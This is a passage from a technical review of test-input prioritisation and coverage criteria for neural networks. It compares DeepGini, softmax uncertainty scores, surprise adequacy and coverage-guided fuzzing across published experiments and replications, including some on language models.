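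Steady improvement is a demanding standard, since a measure can fall at one stage and still rise overall. But each training set contained all the images from the previous one, so the later sets had the advantage of size as well as higher coverage, and the networks still didn't reliably get better.

In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues compared retraining on misclassified images that raised coverage with retraining on misclassified images that didn't. Because all the images were misclassified, the comparison largely isolates the effect of coverage. The retrained networks didn't differ significantly on any of 11 measures, with p-values from 0.079 to 0.487. This is probably the most relevant result for anyone who plans to retrain on coverage-guided tests. It doesn't prove that the two kinds of image are equally good, because a small experiment can miss a real difference. The procedure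 also doesn't equalise the number of images of each kind, so if fewer images raised coverage, they were at a disadvantage.

### Finding more failures, or different ones

Yang and colleagues also compared DeepHunter with two gradient-based attacks, FGSM and PGD. The networks misclassified a significantly larger share of the images generated by the attacks than of those generated by DeepHunter. A tester who only wants many failures therefore has better options than DeepHunter. But the methods change images in different ways, so the comparison doesn't show what coverage contributes.

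In an experiment that Yang and colleagues describe, Harel-Canada and colleagues better isolated the effect of coverage by adding a term to PGD's objective that favours higher neuron coverage. PGD then became worse at producing adversarial examples. DeepXplore's coverage term had a similar effect.

Defenders of coverage can accept finding fewer failures if those failures are more varied. Pei and colleagues made this argument for DeepXplore, but their ablation didn't count distinct causes of failure.

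Yang and colleagues found that retraining networks on images from gradient-based attacks lowered their accuracy on DeepHunter's images, and that retraining on DeepHunter's images didn't fix the failures the attacks had found. This indirect evidence suggests that DeepHunter finds failures the attacks miss, which is a good reason to judge it by the variety of failures it finds as well as their number.

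Retraining with gradient-based attacks didn't repair the failures DeepHunter found, even when Yang and colleagues stopped DeepHunter from rotating and blurring images, which the attacks can't do. This restricted version could only change contrast, brightness, individual pixels and noise. But raising the brightness of a whole image is still very different from the small, precisely aimed changes that PGD makes, so a version of DeepHunter that used the same alterations without measuring coverage might have found the same kinds of failure.

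### Which criteria work on language models

Ren and colleagues tested coverage on transformers with 12 million to 7 billion parameters, including BERT, T5 and a version of LLaMA. These are far smaller than today's leading models, partly because the method needs neuron outputs, which are only accessible in openly available models.

They treated each output of a block's attention and feed-forward modules as a neuron, and averaged its value over all the tokens (words or parts of words) in a text. Averaging keeps the calculation manageable but, like averaging over the positions in an image, can hide a strong local response.

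Ren and colleagues left out several criteria because they required too much computation. One of these counts on-off combinations of neurons within a layer. A layer of 4,096 neurons contains 8.4 million pairs and 11.4 billion groups of three, and each group of three has eight possible states. Another, sign-sign coverage, compares pairs of tests across the whole network, and 5,000 tests form about 12.5 million pairs. The top-k criteria were left out for the same reason. The study kept NC, KMNC, NBC, SNAC, two versions of Neural Coverage (NLC), and causality-aware coverage, which estimates the share of connections through which one neuron demonstrably affects another.

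Some of the coverage criteria were feasible but provided little information. For example, at a threshold of 0.25, 5,000 ordinary texts already brought neuron coverage on BERT to 100%.

### What coverage distinguishes in language models

To separate the effect of mistakes from the effect of altering the text, Ren and colleagues started with 5,000 texts that the model classified correctly. They then added either 5,000 altered versions that it still classified correctly or 5,000 adversarial versions that it misclassified. The mixed test sets of Chen and colleagues lacked this control. On the models built mainly to generate text, such as LLaMA, the correctly classified versions raised NBC by 21.6 percentage points and the misclassified ones raised it by 22.1. Nearly all of the increase therefore came from adding altered texts, whether or not the model misclassified them.

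The clearest exception was neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.75, which rose on the same models by 1.9 points for harmless texts and 4.1 for failing ones. Even this difference may come from the failing texts having been changed more, rather than from the mistakes themselves, because an attack keeps altering a text until the model gets it wrong.

Coverage was much better at detecting a lack of variety. In one experiment, Ren and colleagues compared 5,000 different texts with two sets made by slightly altering a small sample of those texts. One of these repetitive sets also had 5,000 texts, and the other had more. On LLaMA, NBC was 45.0% for the varied set, 36.2% for the larger repetitive set and 26.3% for the smaller one. Size can't explain the varied set's lead, because the larger repetitive set scored lower.

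Most of the other criteria gave the same order. Ren and colleagues found that order in 26 of 33 comparisons on classification tasks and 18 of 22 on text generation. NLC and its variant were the least reliable.

Another experiment varied the number of classes in the test set. The table shows NBC for three sets of correctly classified texts.

| Test set | LLaMA | BERT | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 texts from one class | 31.3% | 39.9% | 30.8% |
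| 5,000 texts from the same class | 32.7% | 42.0% | 35.0% |
| 5,000 texts, half from each of two classes | 45.0% | 49.6% | 49.1% |

Doubling the number of texts from one class raised NBC by 1.4 to 4.2 percentage points, while drawing the additional texts from a second class raised it by 9.7 to 18.3 points. Across the criteria, adding a second class raised coverage more in 30 of 33 comparisons, so coverage can help a tester detect a lopsided test set. Counting the model's predicted classes would be an easier way to find a missing class, because it doesn't require recording neuron outputs. Coverage is more useful for finding gaps in variety within a class, which such a count can't detect.

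### Fuzzing a language model

Ren and colleagues also used coverage to guide a fuzzer that replaced words with synonyms, changed tenses and repeated words. Each version of the fuzzer started from 1,000 texts and produced 10,000 new ones. The table shows how many of the new texts the classifiers got wrong.

| Guidance | Failing texts out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 1,589 |
| NC | 1,604 |
| SNAC | 1,801 |
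| NBC | 1,815 |
| All three | 2,045 |

Neuron coverage added only 15 failures, well within what chance could produce. All three criteria together added 456, a 29% increase. On text-generation tasks, using all three also reduced the models' output quality more than random mutation did, although it took more than two hours.

Ren and colleagues suggest that the criteria work well together because they capture different aspects of the model's activity, but this can't be true of SNAC and NBC, because any text that raises SNAC by pushing a new neuron above its training maximum also raises NBC. Adding SNAC to the other two criteria therefore doesn't make the fuzzer keep any extra texts, so the combined version in effect used only NC and NBC. It still found 230 more failures than NBC alone, even though NC had been almost useless by itself.

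A simpler explanation is that combining the criteria lets more mutants join the queue. The fuzzer can then alter these texts again, and small changes can add up until the model makes a mistake. The unguided version seems to have mutated only the original texts, so the improvement may come from building on earlier mutants rather than from coverage.

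## DeepGini and scores of uncertainty

Coverage criteria describe whole test sets, so they must be adapted to rank single inputs. DeepGini, which Feng and colleagues proposed, calculates a score for each unlabelled input from the classifier's softmax vector, without using the network's internal activity, and ranks the inputs from highest score to lowest. People then label inputs in that order until the budget runs out.

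DeepGini needs only the classifier's outputs, so a tester can use it without access to the network's weights. It also needs no training data and has no settings to choose.

### Two draws from the softmax vector

Feng and colleagues treat the softmax vector as a bag of features. A photograph of a monkey might give a bag that is 94% monkey, 3% dog, 2% cat and 1% tiger. If someone draws a feature from this bag, puts it back and draws again, both will probably be monkey features. In a more even mixture, the two draws will often differ. DeepGini uses the probability that they differ as its measure of how likely the classifier is to be wrong.

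If pᵢ is the softmax score of class i, the chance that both draws give class i is pᵢ². Adding this up over all N classes gives the chance that the draws match, so the chance that they differ is:

Gini(x) = 1 − Σᵢ pᵢ²

For the monkey, the DeepGini score is 1 − (0.8836 + 0.0009 + 0.0004 + 0.0001) = 0.115. The formula is the same as for Gini impurity, which some decision-tree algorithms use to measure how mixed a group of examples is.

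Some algebra turns the formula into:

Gini(x) = (1 − 1/N) − Σᵢ (pᵢ − 1/N)²

The sum is now the squared distance between the softmax vector and an even one. The score therefore reaches its maximum of 1 − 1/N only when all classes have equal softmax values. This maximum is 0.5 for two classes and 0.9 for ten. Feng and colleagues prove the same result with calculus and present it as support for their measure, but many other scores also peak at the even vector.

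The two-draw argument gives the DeepGini value an exact meaning, but it doesn't show that the value predicts mistakes. That depends on whether the network spreads its scores more evenly across classes when it gets an input wrong. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't always true, since a network can give a wrong class a high score.

The assumption holds for the dim picture that the two-pixel classifier gets wrong. Its softmax vector is (0.367, 0.316, 0.316), so its Gini score is 0.665, just below the three-class maximum of 0.667. The correctly classified picture with a = 0.9 and b = 0.2 scores 0.371. But like surprise adequacy, DeepGini gives the dim picture the same score as the correctly classified picture with a = 0.05 and b = 0, so a tester would have to label both.

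### Ranking four inputs

Feng and colleagues illustrate the method with four inputs and three classes. The table adds three other uncertainty scores, which the next few paragraphs define.

| Input | Softmax vector | Gini | Entropy | Least confidence | 1 − margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) | 0.62 | 1.03 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| B | (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) | 0.34 | 0.64 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| C | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
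| D | (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) | 0.64 | 1.05 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

For input A, the Gini score is 1 − (0.09 + 0.25 + 0.04) = 0.62. Sorting the Gini scores from highest to lowest gives the order D, A, C, B. A tester who could label only two inputs would choose D and A.

Entropy comes from information theory. It measures how unpredictable a draw from the softmax vector is:

Entropy(x) = −Σᵢ pᵢ · ln pᵢ

Feng and colleagues called entropy almost equivalent to their Gini score, but preferred the Gini score because it needs no logarithms or knowledge of information theory. They didn't compare the two in an experiment.

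Least confidence looks only at the top score:

Least confidence(x) = 1 − maxᵢ pᵢ

Margin is the gap between the highest and second-highest scores. A small margin means the input lies close to the boundary between two classes, so a slight change to it might alter the prediction. Subtracting the margin from 1 gives a score that rises with uncertainty, like the others. *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization* (Weiss and Tonella, 2022), a replication of DeepGini, calls least confidence "Vanilla Softmax" and margin the "Prediction-Confidence Score". It describes least confidence as a common naive baseline and notes that it also has a single maximum, reached when all classes have equal scores.

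All four scores rank the example inputs in the same order, so the example gives no reason to choose one score over another.

### When the scores agree

With two classes, the four scores always rank inputs in the same order. If the higher class probability is p, the other is 1 − p. The Gini score is then 2p(1 − p), least confidence is 1 − p, and 1 minus the margin is 2(1 − p). These three scores and entropy all fall as p rises from 0.5 to 1. When Weiss and Tonella tested the four scores on classifying film reviews as positive or negative, the results for ranking failing inputs were the same to the last printed digit.

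With three classes, the scores can disagree, because inputs with the same top score can divide the remainder differently. Four softmax vectors are enough to make all four scores produce different orders:

| Softmax vector | Gini | Entropy | Least confidence | 1 − margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | 0.66 | 1.09 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
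| (0.7, 0.15, 0.15) | 0.47 | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

Least confidence ranks the vectors in the order shown. Margin puts (0.5, 0.5, 0) first because its two leading classes are tied. The Gini score moves (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) ahead of (0.5, 0.5, 0) because its probability is spread over three classes instead of two. Entropy moves (0.5, 0.5, 0) further down, to last place.

### What perfect calibration would imply

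One way to settle such disagreements is to assume that the network is perfectly calibrated, so each score is the true chance that the input belongs to that class. The classifier is wrong whenever the true class isn't the one with the top score, so the chance of a mistake is exactly 1 − maxᵢ pᵢ, which is the least-confidence score. An input with the vector (0.5, 0.5, 0) then has a 50% chance of being misclassified, whichever of the tied classes the network picks, and one with (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) has a 40% chance.

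The Gini score therefore puts this pair in the wrong order. If a pool contained 1,000 inputs with each vector and testers could label only 1,000 of them, they would find about 400 failing inputs using the Gini order and about 500 using least confidence.

Under perfect calibration, the Gini score is the chance of error for a classifier that picks its answer at random, using the softmax scores as probabilities. The true class and the answer are then two independent draws from the same distribution, and the classifier is wrong when they differ. For (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), that chance is 56%. Real classifiers always pick the class with the top score, so their chance of error here is 40%, however that 40% is divided among the other classes.

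The Gini score and least confidence can rank inputs differently, especially when the network is less confident. With ten classes, a top score of 0.9 gives a Gini score between 0.180 and 0.189, and a top score of 0.8 gives one between 0.320 and 0.356. These ranges don't overlap, so both methods rank the input with the top score of 0.8 as more uncertain. A top score of 0.6 gives a Gini score between 0.48 and 0.62, and a top score of 0.5 gives one between 0.50 and 0.72. These ranges overlap widely, so the two methods can disagree about which input is more uncertain.

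The two methods therefore disagree mostly about inputs that both already place near the front. An accurate network has few such inputs, and swapping them hardly changes the overall ordering. The swaps could matter more to a tester who can label only the first few dozen inputs.

This argument shows that the two-draw derivation gives no theoretical reason to prefer the Gini score to least confidence, the simplest alternative. It doesn't show that least confidence works better in practice, because real networks are not perfectly calibrated. An overconfident network might be wrong more often on inputs like (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) than on inputs like (0.5, 0.5, 0), in which case the Gini order would be better. A ranking doesn't need calibrated scores, though. If a network is right 70% of the time when its top score is 0.9 and 90% when it is 0.99, it is overconfident, but least confidence still puts the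 riskier inputs first.

### Measuring an ordering with APFD

To compare orderings, Feng and colleagues use the average percentage of faults detected (APFD), a standard measure in ordinary software testing. Imagine a graph with the share of inputs labelled so far on the horizontal axis and the share of failing inputs found on the vertical axis. A good ordering makes the curve rise quickly, and APFD is the area under it. For n inputs, of which k fail, let oᵢ be the position of the i-th failing input in the ordering. Then:

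APFD = 1 − (Σᵢ oᵢ)/(k · n) + 1/(2n)

Suppose the order is D, A, C, B, and inputs D and C fail. They are in positions 1 and 3, so APFD is 1 − 4/8 + 1/8 = 0.625.

The ideal order puts D and C in the first two positions but scores only 1 − 3/8 + 1/8 = 0.75. The worst order puts them last and scores 0.25. In general, the best score is 1 − k/(2n) and the worst is k/(2n), so both depend on how many inputs fail. Feng and colleagues therefore rescale APFD so that the worst order scores 0 and the best scores 1. The example's score of 0.625 becomes (0.625 − 0.25)/(0.75 − 0.25) = 0.75.

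Normalised APFD is also the chance that a randomly chosen failing input comes before a randomly chosen correct one. In the example, three of the four pairs of a failing and a correct input are in the right order, since D comes before both A and B, and C comes before B but after A. Normalised APFD is therefore the same quantity as the AUC in the surprise adequacy experiments, and a random order scores 0.5 on average.

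APFD is calculated over the whole ordering, so it can hide differences that matter to a tester who can label only a few inputs. If two of ten inputs fail, an order that puts them in positions 1 and 8 has the same APFD as one that puts them in positions 4 and 5, because both pairs of positions add up to 9. But a tester who can label only three inputs finds one failing input with the first order and none with the second.

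### Ranking by coverage

Feng and colleagues compared DeepGini with the two coverage orderings from their example of a program with eight statements. The coverage-total method (CTM) ranks tests by their total coverage. The coverage-additional method (CAM) ranks them by how much coverage each adds to that of the tests already chosen. Once no remaining test adds coverage, CAM ranks the rest by CTM.

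The two-pixel classifier shows how both methods work with neuron coverage at a threshold of 0:

| Picture | Neurons covered | Gini | Classifier's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.9, b = 0.2 | h₁, h₃ | 0.371 | Correct |
| a = 0.2, b = 0.9 | h₂, h₃ | 0.371 | Correct |
| a = 0.8, b = 0.1 | h₁ | 0.335 | Correct |
| a = 0.45, b = 0.40 | h₁ | 0.665 | Wrong |

CTM starts with the two pictures that cover two neurons each and finishes with the two that cover one each. CAM also starts with a picture that covers two neurons, then picks its mirror image, which adds the last uncovered neuron. CAM then uses CTM to order the other two pictures, which are tied. Both methods therefore put the failing picture third or fourth, depending on how they break the tie, while DeepGini puts it first.

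Ties are much more common with TKNC, surprise coverage and KMNC, which give all or nearly all individual inputs the same score. Feng and colleagues therefore used only CAM for these criteria.

CAM can be very slow, because after each choice it has to recalculate what every remaining input would add. With n inputs and m items to cover, the work grows in proportion to m · n². LeNet-5 has 258 neurons by Feng and colleagues' count, so KMNC with 1,000 sections per neuron has 258,000 items. For 10,000 images, m · n² is about 26 trillion, whereas DeepGini only has to sort 10,000 numbers. testingautomated-usi's *Utilities*, from the developers of a software library for comparing such methods, reports that research, including their own, shows hardly any advantage from CAM.

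### The evaluation

Feng and colleagues tested DeepGini on four datasets with two networks each:

- LeNet-1 and LeNet-5 on MNIST;
- ResNet-20 and VGG-16 on CIFAR-10;
- LeNet-1 and ResNet-20 on Fashion-MNIST;
- LeNet-5 and VGG-16 on SVHN.

For each of the eight pairs, they ranked the original test images, and then a pool that also contained adversarial images. They give detailed results only for LeNet-5 on MNIST and write that the other pairs show similar trends. The table gives normalised APFD for CAM. The second column shows how many of the 10,000 original images it took to match the coverage of the whole set.

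| Method | Images to reach maximum coverage | APFD, original images | APFD, with adversarial images |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC, threshold 0 | 1 | 0.638 | 0.340 |
| NC, threshold 0.75 | 22 | 0.384 | 0.307 |
| NBC | 38 | 0.638 | 0.339 |
| SNAC | 35 | 0.639 | 0.340 |
| TKNC, k = 1 | 86 | 0.023 | 0.001 |
| Surprise coverage, likelihood-based | 220 | 0.658 | 0.503 |
| Surprise coverage, distance-based | 531 | 0.658 | 0.490 |
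| KMNC, k = 1,000 | 8,814 | 0.599 | No result in 12 hours |
| DeepGini | – | 0.984 | 0.991 |

DeepGini's score of 0.984 on the original images is very good. Suppose 104 of the 10,000 images fail, as they did for DeepXplore's LeNet-5. In a random order, a failing image would be at around position 5,000 on average. With a score of 0.984, the average is around position 210, because only about 160 correctly classified images and 50 other failing images come before it.

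DeepGini was also the fastest method. It ranked the original images in 0.45 seconds, while distance-based surprise coverage took nearly 20 minutes and KMNC took nine and a half hours. Most of the other criteria took a few seconds longer than DeepGini, a difference that is trivial next to the time people spend on labelling.

The score of 0.991 on the pool with adversarial images is less informative. Weiss and Tonella argue that adversarial images give an unfair advantage to any method that uses the softmax vector. Attacks typically make the smallest change that produces a wrong answer, so they tend to stop when the wrong class scores only slightly higher than the right one. If an attack on a two-class network stops at (0.49, 0.51), the Gini score is almost at its maximum of 0.5, which marks the image as highly uncertain. Ordinary mistakes are not produced this way, and the network may make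 some of them with high confidence.

### How ties affect the coverage scores

Most of the coverage scores depend little on coverage. With TKNC, for example, CAM chose 86 images for the coverage they added. The other 9,914 were tied, so their order depended entirely on how the program broke ties. KMNC is the main exception, since CAM kept reaching new sections until the 8,814th image.

Feng and colleagues write that CTM orders tied tests randomly. Random tie-breaking should give a score close to 0.5. If about 100 of the 10,000 images fail, a random order's score has a standard deviation of about 0.03. TKNC's score of 0.023 is about 17 standard deviations below 0.5, and choosing 86 images first can't explain much of that gap.

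The scores of about 0.638 are also suspicious. Feng and colleagues tried three versions of SNAC, with the upper limit raised by zero, half or one standard deviation of the neuron's output. In the strictest version, only two of the 258 neurons ever exceeded their limit, so nearly all the images were probably tied at zero. That version still scored 0.638, as did neuron coverage with a threshold of 0 and several versions of NBC. In each of these cases, CTM and CAM gave the same score to within 0.001. If the program had broken the ties at random in each run, the scores would have varied by several hundredths.

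The program probably left tied images in some fixed order, such as the order in which they were stored. This is an inference from the published figures, and only the released code could confirm it. The order must also have differed between criteria, since SNAC and TKNC got such different scores. The TKNC figures would make sense if the program put all the tied images that the network classified correctly before those it misclassified. The score would then be roughly the share of failing images that CAM picked before the ties began, which implies plausible counts. A score of 0.023 corresponds to two or three failing images among the first 86. On the pool with adversarial images, where about 40,000 images fail, a score of 0.001 corresponds to between 20 and 60 among the first 96.

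Weiss and Tonella's results support this reading. They wrote their own program without consulting the original code and averaged over 100 trained networks. On the original MNIST images, TKNC with k = 1 scored 49.75% and SNAC between 51% and 52%, about what a random order would give. Their networks were not identical to those in the original paper, but that is unlikely to explain the gap between 2% and 50%.

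Some of the other coverage scores appear to be sound. Neuron coverage with a threshold of 0.75 scored 38.5% with CTM, and Weiss and Tonella got 38.6%. Images differ in how many neurons they push above 0.75, so CTM can rank them. Images with many strongly active neurons seem less likely to fail, perhaps because clearly written digits produce strong responses, so reversing the order would work better. Surprise coverage also scored about 65% in both papers.

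This doesn't cast doubt on DeepGini's own score, because two images rarely have exactly the same softmax vector. But it does change the meaning of DeepGini's lead over coverage. A fair score for criteria such as TKNC and SNAC is about 0.5, so they don't help rank these images, but they don't systematically put failing images last either. Feng and colleagues marked the random order in their graphs and concluded that coverage can be worse than random. That seems right for neuron coverage at the higher threshold, but TKNC's worse-than-random result is probably due to the tie-breaking.

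The choice of baselines also limits what the experiment can show. Surprise adequacy gives every input its own score, so Feng and colleagues could have ranked the images by that score directly. They instead sorted the scores into 1,000 buckets and ranked by how many buckets the images filled, which discards most of the information. Weiss and Tonella later ranked by the raw scores and got much better results, though still worse than DeepGini's. Feng and colleagues also left out entropy, least confidence and margin. Their experiment therefore shows that the softmax vector predicts mistakes much better than coverage does, but not that the Gini formula contributes to this advantage.

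### Retraining on the highest-ranked images

Feng and colleagues also tested whether the images that DeepGini ranks highest are useful for retraining. They justify this by citing active learning, in which an algorithm selects the examples to be labelled, often those for which its predictions are least certain. The experiment used only adversarial images because the networks already classified more than 90% of the original images correctly, which left less room for improvement.

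For each network, they split the adversarial images in half. They ranked one half with each method, added the highest-ranked 10% to the training data, retrained the network, and measured its accuracy on the other half.

| Dataset and network | DeepGini | Coverage orderings |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-1 | 0.99 | 0.82–0.91 |
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 1.00 | 0.84–0.93 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 0.98 | 0.91–0.93 |
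| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 0.93 | 0.75–0.82 |
| Fashion-MNIST, LeNet-1 | 0.89 | 0.77–0.83 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet-20 | 0.98 | 0.91–0.95 |
| SVHN, LeNet-5 | 0.93 | 0.80–0.82 |
| SVHN, VGG-16 | 0.97 | 0.67–0.80 |
| Average | 0.96 | 0.83–0.85 |

DeepGini gave the highest accuracy after retraining for all eight networks. Feng and colleagues report that accuracy on the adversarial images was 0 before retraining, so any method would have selected only failing inputs. DeepGini's advantage therefore can't come from finding more failures, which is the purpose of the Gini score. It must have selected failing images that were more useful for training, perhaps because they lie close to the boundary between classes.

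Ties may again be part of the explanation. For LeNet-5 on MNIST, each method selected about 2,000 images from a pool of nearly 20,000 generated by four attacks. If the program kept tied images in a fixed order that grouped them by attack, a coverage-based method could have selected mostly images from one attack. Retraining would then have used few images from the other three. The paper doesn't give enough detail to rule this out.

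A baseline of 2,000 randomly selected adversarial images would have avoided that problem and shown how much of the improvement occurs without prioritisation. The paper's results table has no such baseline, so DeepGini's lead of 11 to 13 percentage points could arise because DeepGini selects useful images, because the coverage orderings select poor ones, or both. The table also omits accuracy on ordinary images, which retraining on thousands of adversarial ones might lower.

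## Replications and rival ranking methods

In 2022, Weiss and Tonella replicated the DeepGini experiments on a large scale and added the simpler softmax scores that Feng and colleagues had left out. Other researchers have tried to improve on softmax scores by adding information, such as an input's distance from the training data or the network's known mistakes on similar inputs. Their methods often rank inputs better, but several use labels that DeepGini doesn't need.

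### How the replication worked

Weiss and Tonella compared DeepGini with 38 other rankings. Of these, 24 used neuron coverage, 10 used surprise and 4 used uncertainty (least confidence, margin, entropy and Monte Carlo dropout). They kept three of the original datasets and replaced the fourth, SVHN, with film reviews from IMDB, which a transformer classified as positive or negative.

For each dataset, they ranked the inputs in two pools, the ordinary test set and a shifted pool that also contained corrupted inputs, such as blurred or noisy images and reviews with typing errors or wrong autocorrections. They left out adversarial examples, which they thought would favour softmax scores.

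The study trained each network 100 times because chance differences in training can change the results. Of the 32,200 trained models, about 400 were the original networks and the rest were copies retrained on selected inputs.

Weiss and Tonella used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test on each pair of rankings to check whether one ranking's lead was too consistent across runs to be due to chance. They measured the size of the lead with the Vargha-Delaney effect size. The 39 rankings form 741 pairs, so some would differ significantly by chance alone. To correct for this, they multiplied every p-value by 741.

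### Does DeepGini beat the simpler scores?

The table gives the average APFD for the ordinary pool and then for the shifted pool. A random order scores about 50%. The last row shows the best of the eight coverage rankings in the paper's main table, chosen separately for each pool.

| Ranking | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGini | 98.2%, 87.8% | 86.4%, 72.4% | 70.9%, 68.9% | 73.5%, 68.9% |
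| Least confidence | 98.2%, 88.1% | 86.4%, 72.3% | 70.8%, 68.8% | 73.5%, 68.9% |
| 1 − margin | 98.2%, 88.6% | 86.3%, 71.8% | 70.6%, 68.5% | 73.5%, 68.9% |
| Entropy | 98.2%, 87.3% | 86.0%, 72.5% | 71.0%, 69.0% | 73.5%, 68.9% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 97.4%, 90.6% | 83.7%, 73.1% | – | 60.4%, 56.6% |
| Surprise, distance-based | 92.5%, 69.7% | 76.7%, 71.5% | 61.2%, 57.9% | 66.2%, 65.2% |
| Surprise, likelihood-based | 87.5%, 65.1% | 61.0%, 64.3% | 49.8%, 47.3% | 55.8%, 56.1% |
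| Best coverage ranking | 56.9%, 70.4% | 50.5%, 59.6% | 50.4%, 50.8% | 60.1%, 54.0% |

DeepGini beat coverage and surprise in every column, and its leads were large and statistically significant. But it didn't beat the simpler softmax scores, and there was no significant difference between DeepGini, least confidence and entropy. The tests could have missed a small difference because the correction was so strict, but the four softmax scores were never more than 1.4 percentage points apart. DeepGini's success therefore comes from using the softmax vector, and the Gini formula adds little or nothing.

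The drop in APFD from MNIST to CIFAR-10 is smaller than the raw scores suggest. Weiss and Tonella don't mention rescaling APFD, and about 31% of the ordinary CIFAR-10 images fail, so even a perfect order would score only about 85%. On the rescaled measure from the previous section, DeepGini's 70.9% on CIFAR-10 becomes about 80%, compared with 99% on MNIST.

Neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.75 scored below 50% in every pool, and only 26.5% on the ordinary film reviews. Coverage-based ranking puts the inputs with the highest coverage first. Reversing that order would raise the film-review score to 73.5%, so a tester who labelled the reviews with the lowest coverage first would have done as well as with DeepGini.

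### Choosing inputs for retraining

Weiss and Tonella also used the rankings to choose which inputs to label for retraining. They split each pool in two, added the highest-ranked inputs from one part to the training data, and measured accuracy on the other. They used random selection as a baseline. The table shows accuracy on the shifted pools.

| Selection | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | IMDB |
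|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 93.68% | 72.17% | 64.74% | 80.28% |
| Random | 95.52% | 75.20% | 65.66% | 81.45% |
| DeepGini | 96.41% | 76.50% | 66.23% | 81.82% |
| Least confidence | 96.42% | 76.64% | 66.08% | 81.83% |
| Surprise, distance-based | 96.32% | 76.61% | 66.04% | 81.93% |
| KMNC, k = 2 | 93.65% | 73.24% | 65.64% | 81.43% |

Random selection achieves 62–76% of DeepGini's improvement over the original network. On the ordinary pools, no ranking in the paper's main table beat random selection by more than 0.3 percentage points. The 11 to 13 point lead over coverage that Feng and colleagues reported is therefore weak evidence about retraining on more realistic inputs.

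Surprise beat DeepGini by 0.11 points on the shifted film reviews. Weiss and Tonella's claim that it "clearly outperformed" DeepGini overstates this lead, especially as they found no significant difference overall between distance-based surprise and the uncertainty scores.

### Disagreement among predictions

Byun and colleagues had already compared confidence, uncertainty and surprise for ranking test inputs in *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks* (2019), published the same year as DeepGini. They measured confidence with a simple softmax score, the entropy of the softmax vector. But they considered such scores unreliable because an attack can make a network label a picture of an ostrich as a panda with 99% confidence. Weiss and colleagues list the paper among those in which other methods outperformed surprise.

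Monte Carlo dropout measures uncertainty by running a network many times on the same input with dropout left on. Dropout is a training technique that randomly sets some neuron outputs to zero, and it is normally switched off after training. Leaving it on means that repeated runs can give different answers. If 150 of 200 runs answer "3" and the other 50 answer "8", a quarter of them disagree with the most common answer. Weiss and Tonella used this fraction, called the variation ratio, as the score.

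Some researchers instead average the softmax vectors from all the runs and take the entropy of the average. This entropy reflects uncertainty within each run as well as disagreement between runs. Ten runs that all give (0.5, 0.5) have the same average, and so the same entropy, as five that give (1, 0) and five that give (0, 1).

*TopoMap* (2025), whose method uses only the features of the inputs, notes that dropout also works for networks that predict a number, such as a steering angle. Softmax scores work only for classifiers. But dropout took 221 seconds to rank the MNIST images with 200 runs per image, while DeepGini took about one second.

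Dropout was 2.8 percentage points better than DeepGini on the shifted MNIST pool and 0.7 points better on the shifted Fashion-MNIST pool, but slightly worse on both ordinary pools. On film reviews, it was more than 12 points worse. One possible reason is that with only two classes, all 200 runs may agree on many reviews, leaving them tied at zero.

With an ensemble, a tester trains several copies of a network from different random starting weights and ranks inputs by how much the copies' answers differ. Ten copies require ten times as much training as dropout, which needs only one trained network. Weiss and Tonella didn't test ensembles, although their 100 copies of each network would have made this fairly easy.

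### Distance from the training data

The simplest way to prioritise inputs by surprise adequacy is to label those with the highest scores first. On ordinary MNIST images, Weiss and Tonella got an APFD of 92.5% when they ranked inputs by their raw distance-based scores. They got roughly 65% when they ranked by surprise coverage, as Feng and colleagues had.

Even the raw scores did worse than DeepGini, and they took much longer to compute. Distance-based surprise took nearly 18 minutes on MNIST because it compares each test input with the training data. Processing several batches at once is faster, but Weiss and Tonella calculate that a moderate setting could need over 98 gigabytes of memory.

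A variant based on the Mahalanobis distance needs only the average neuron outputs and their covariance matrix, so it doesn't have to compare individual inputs. It took one minute on MNIST and scored 89.9%.

*When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent method, DuFP, which ranks inputs by a weighted average of an ambiguity score and an atypicality score. Both scores use the outputs of the network's second-to-last layer to estimate how densely each class's training examples cluster around the new input. The ambiguity score rises when another class fits the input almost as well as the predicted class. The atypicality score rises when the predicted class has few examples nearby.

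DuFP was tested on four image datasets and two text datasets, each with ordinary, corrupted and adversarial pools. The rival methods included DeepGini, least confidence, margin and entropy. DuFP had the highest APFD in 14 of the 18 pools and the second-highest in the other four.

On average, DuFP's APFD was 5.9% higher than DeepGini's in relative terms. Most of this lead came from the adversarial pools for Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Without those three, the published scores give an average lead of about 2%.

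DeepGini scored about 50% on those three pools, no better than chance, whereas Feng and colleagues reported 99% on adversarial digits. Some attacks keep changing an image after the network has misclassified it, which can make the network confident in the wrong class. Adversarial images may therefore make softmax scores more or less effective, depending on the attack.

The same experiment is less informative about surprise because Li, Chen and colleagues ranked by surprise coverage, the weaker of the two approaches. Most surprise rankings scored close to 50%.

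### Mutating inputs and models

PRIMA assumes that a network is more likely to be wrong about an input if small changes easily alter its answer. According to *RiskBlend* (Srinivasan and Raphael, 2026), PRIMA makes many altered copies, or mutants, of both the input and the network. It uses the results from these mutants to describe each input, and trains a model to rank inputs from the descriptions.

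This takes much more work than DeepGini. For instance, with 100 mutated networks and 100 mutated copies of each input, a tester would need 200 extra predictions per input. The ranking model also has to learn from inputs whose correct labels are known.

Li, Chen and colleagues tested PRIMA on three image datasets. Its available code didn't work with their transformers. The table gives APFD.

| Dataset and pool | DeepGini | PRIMA |
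|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, ordinary | 83.7% | 85.4% |
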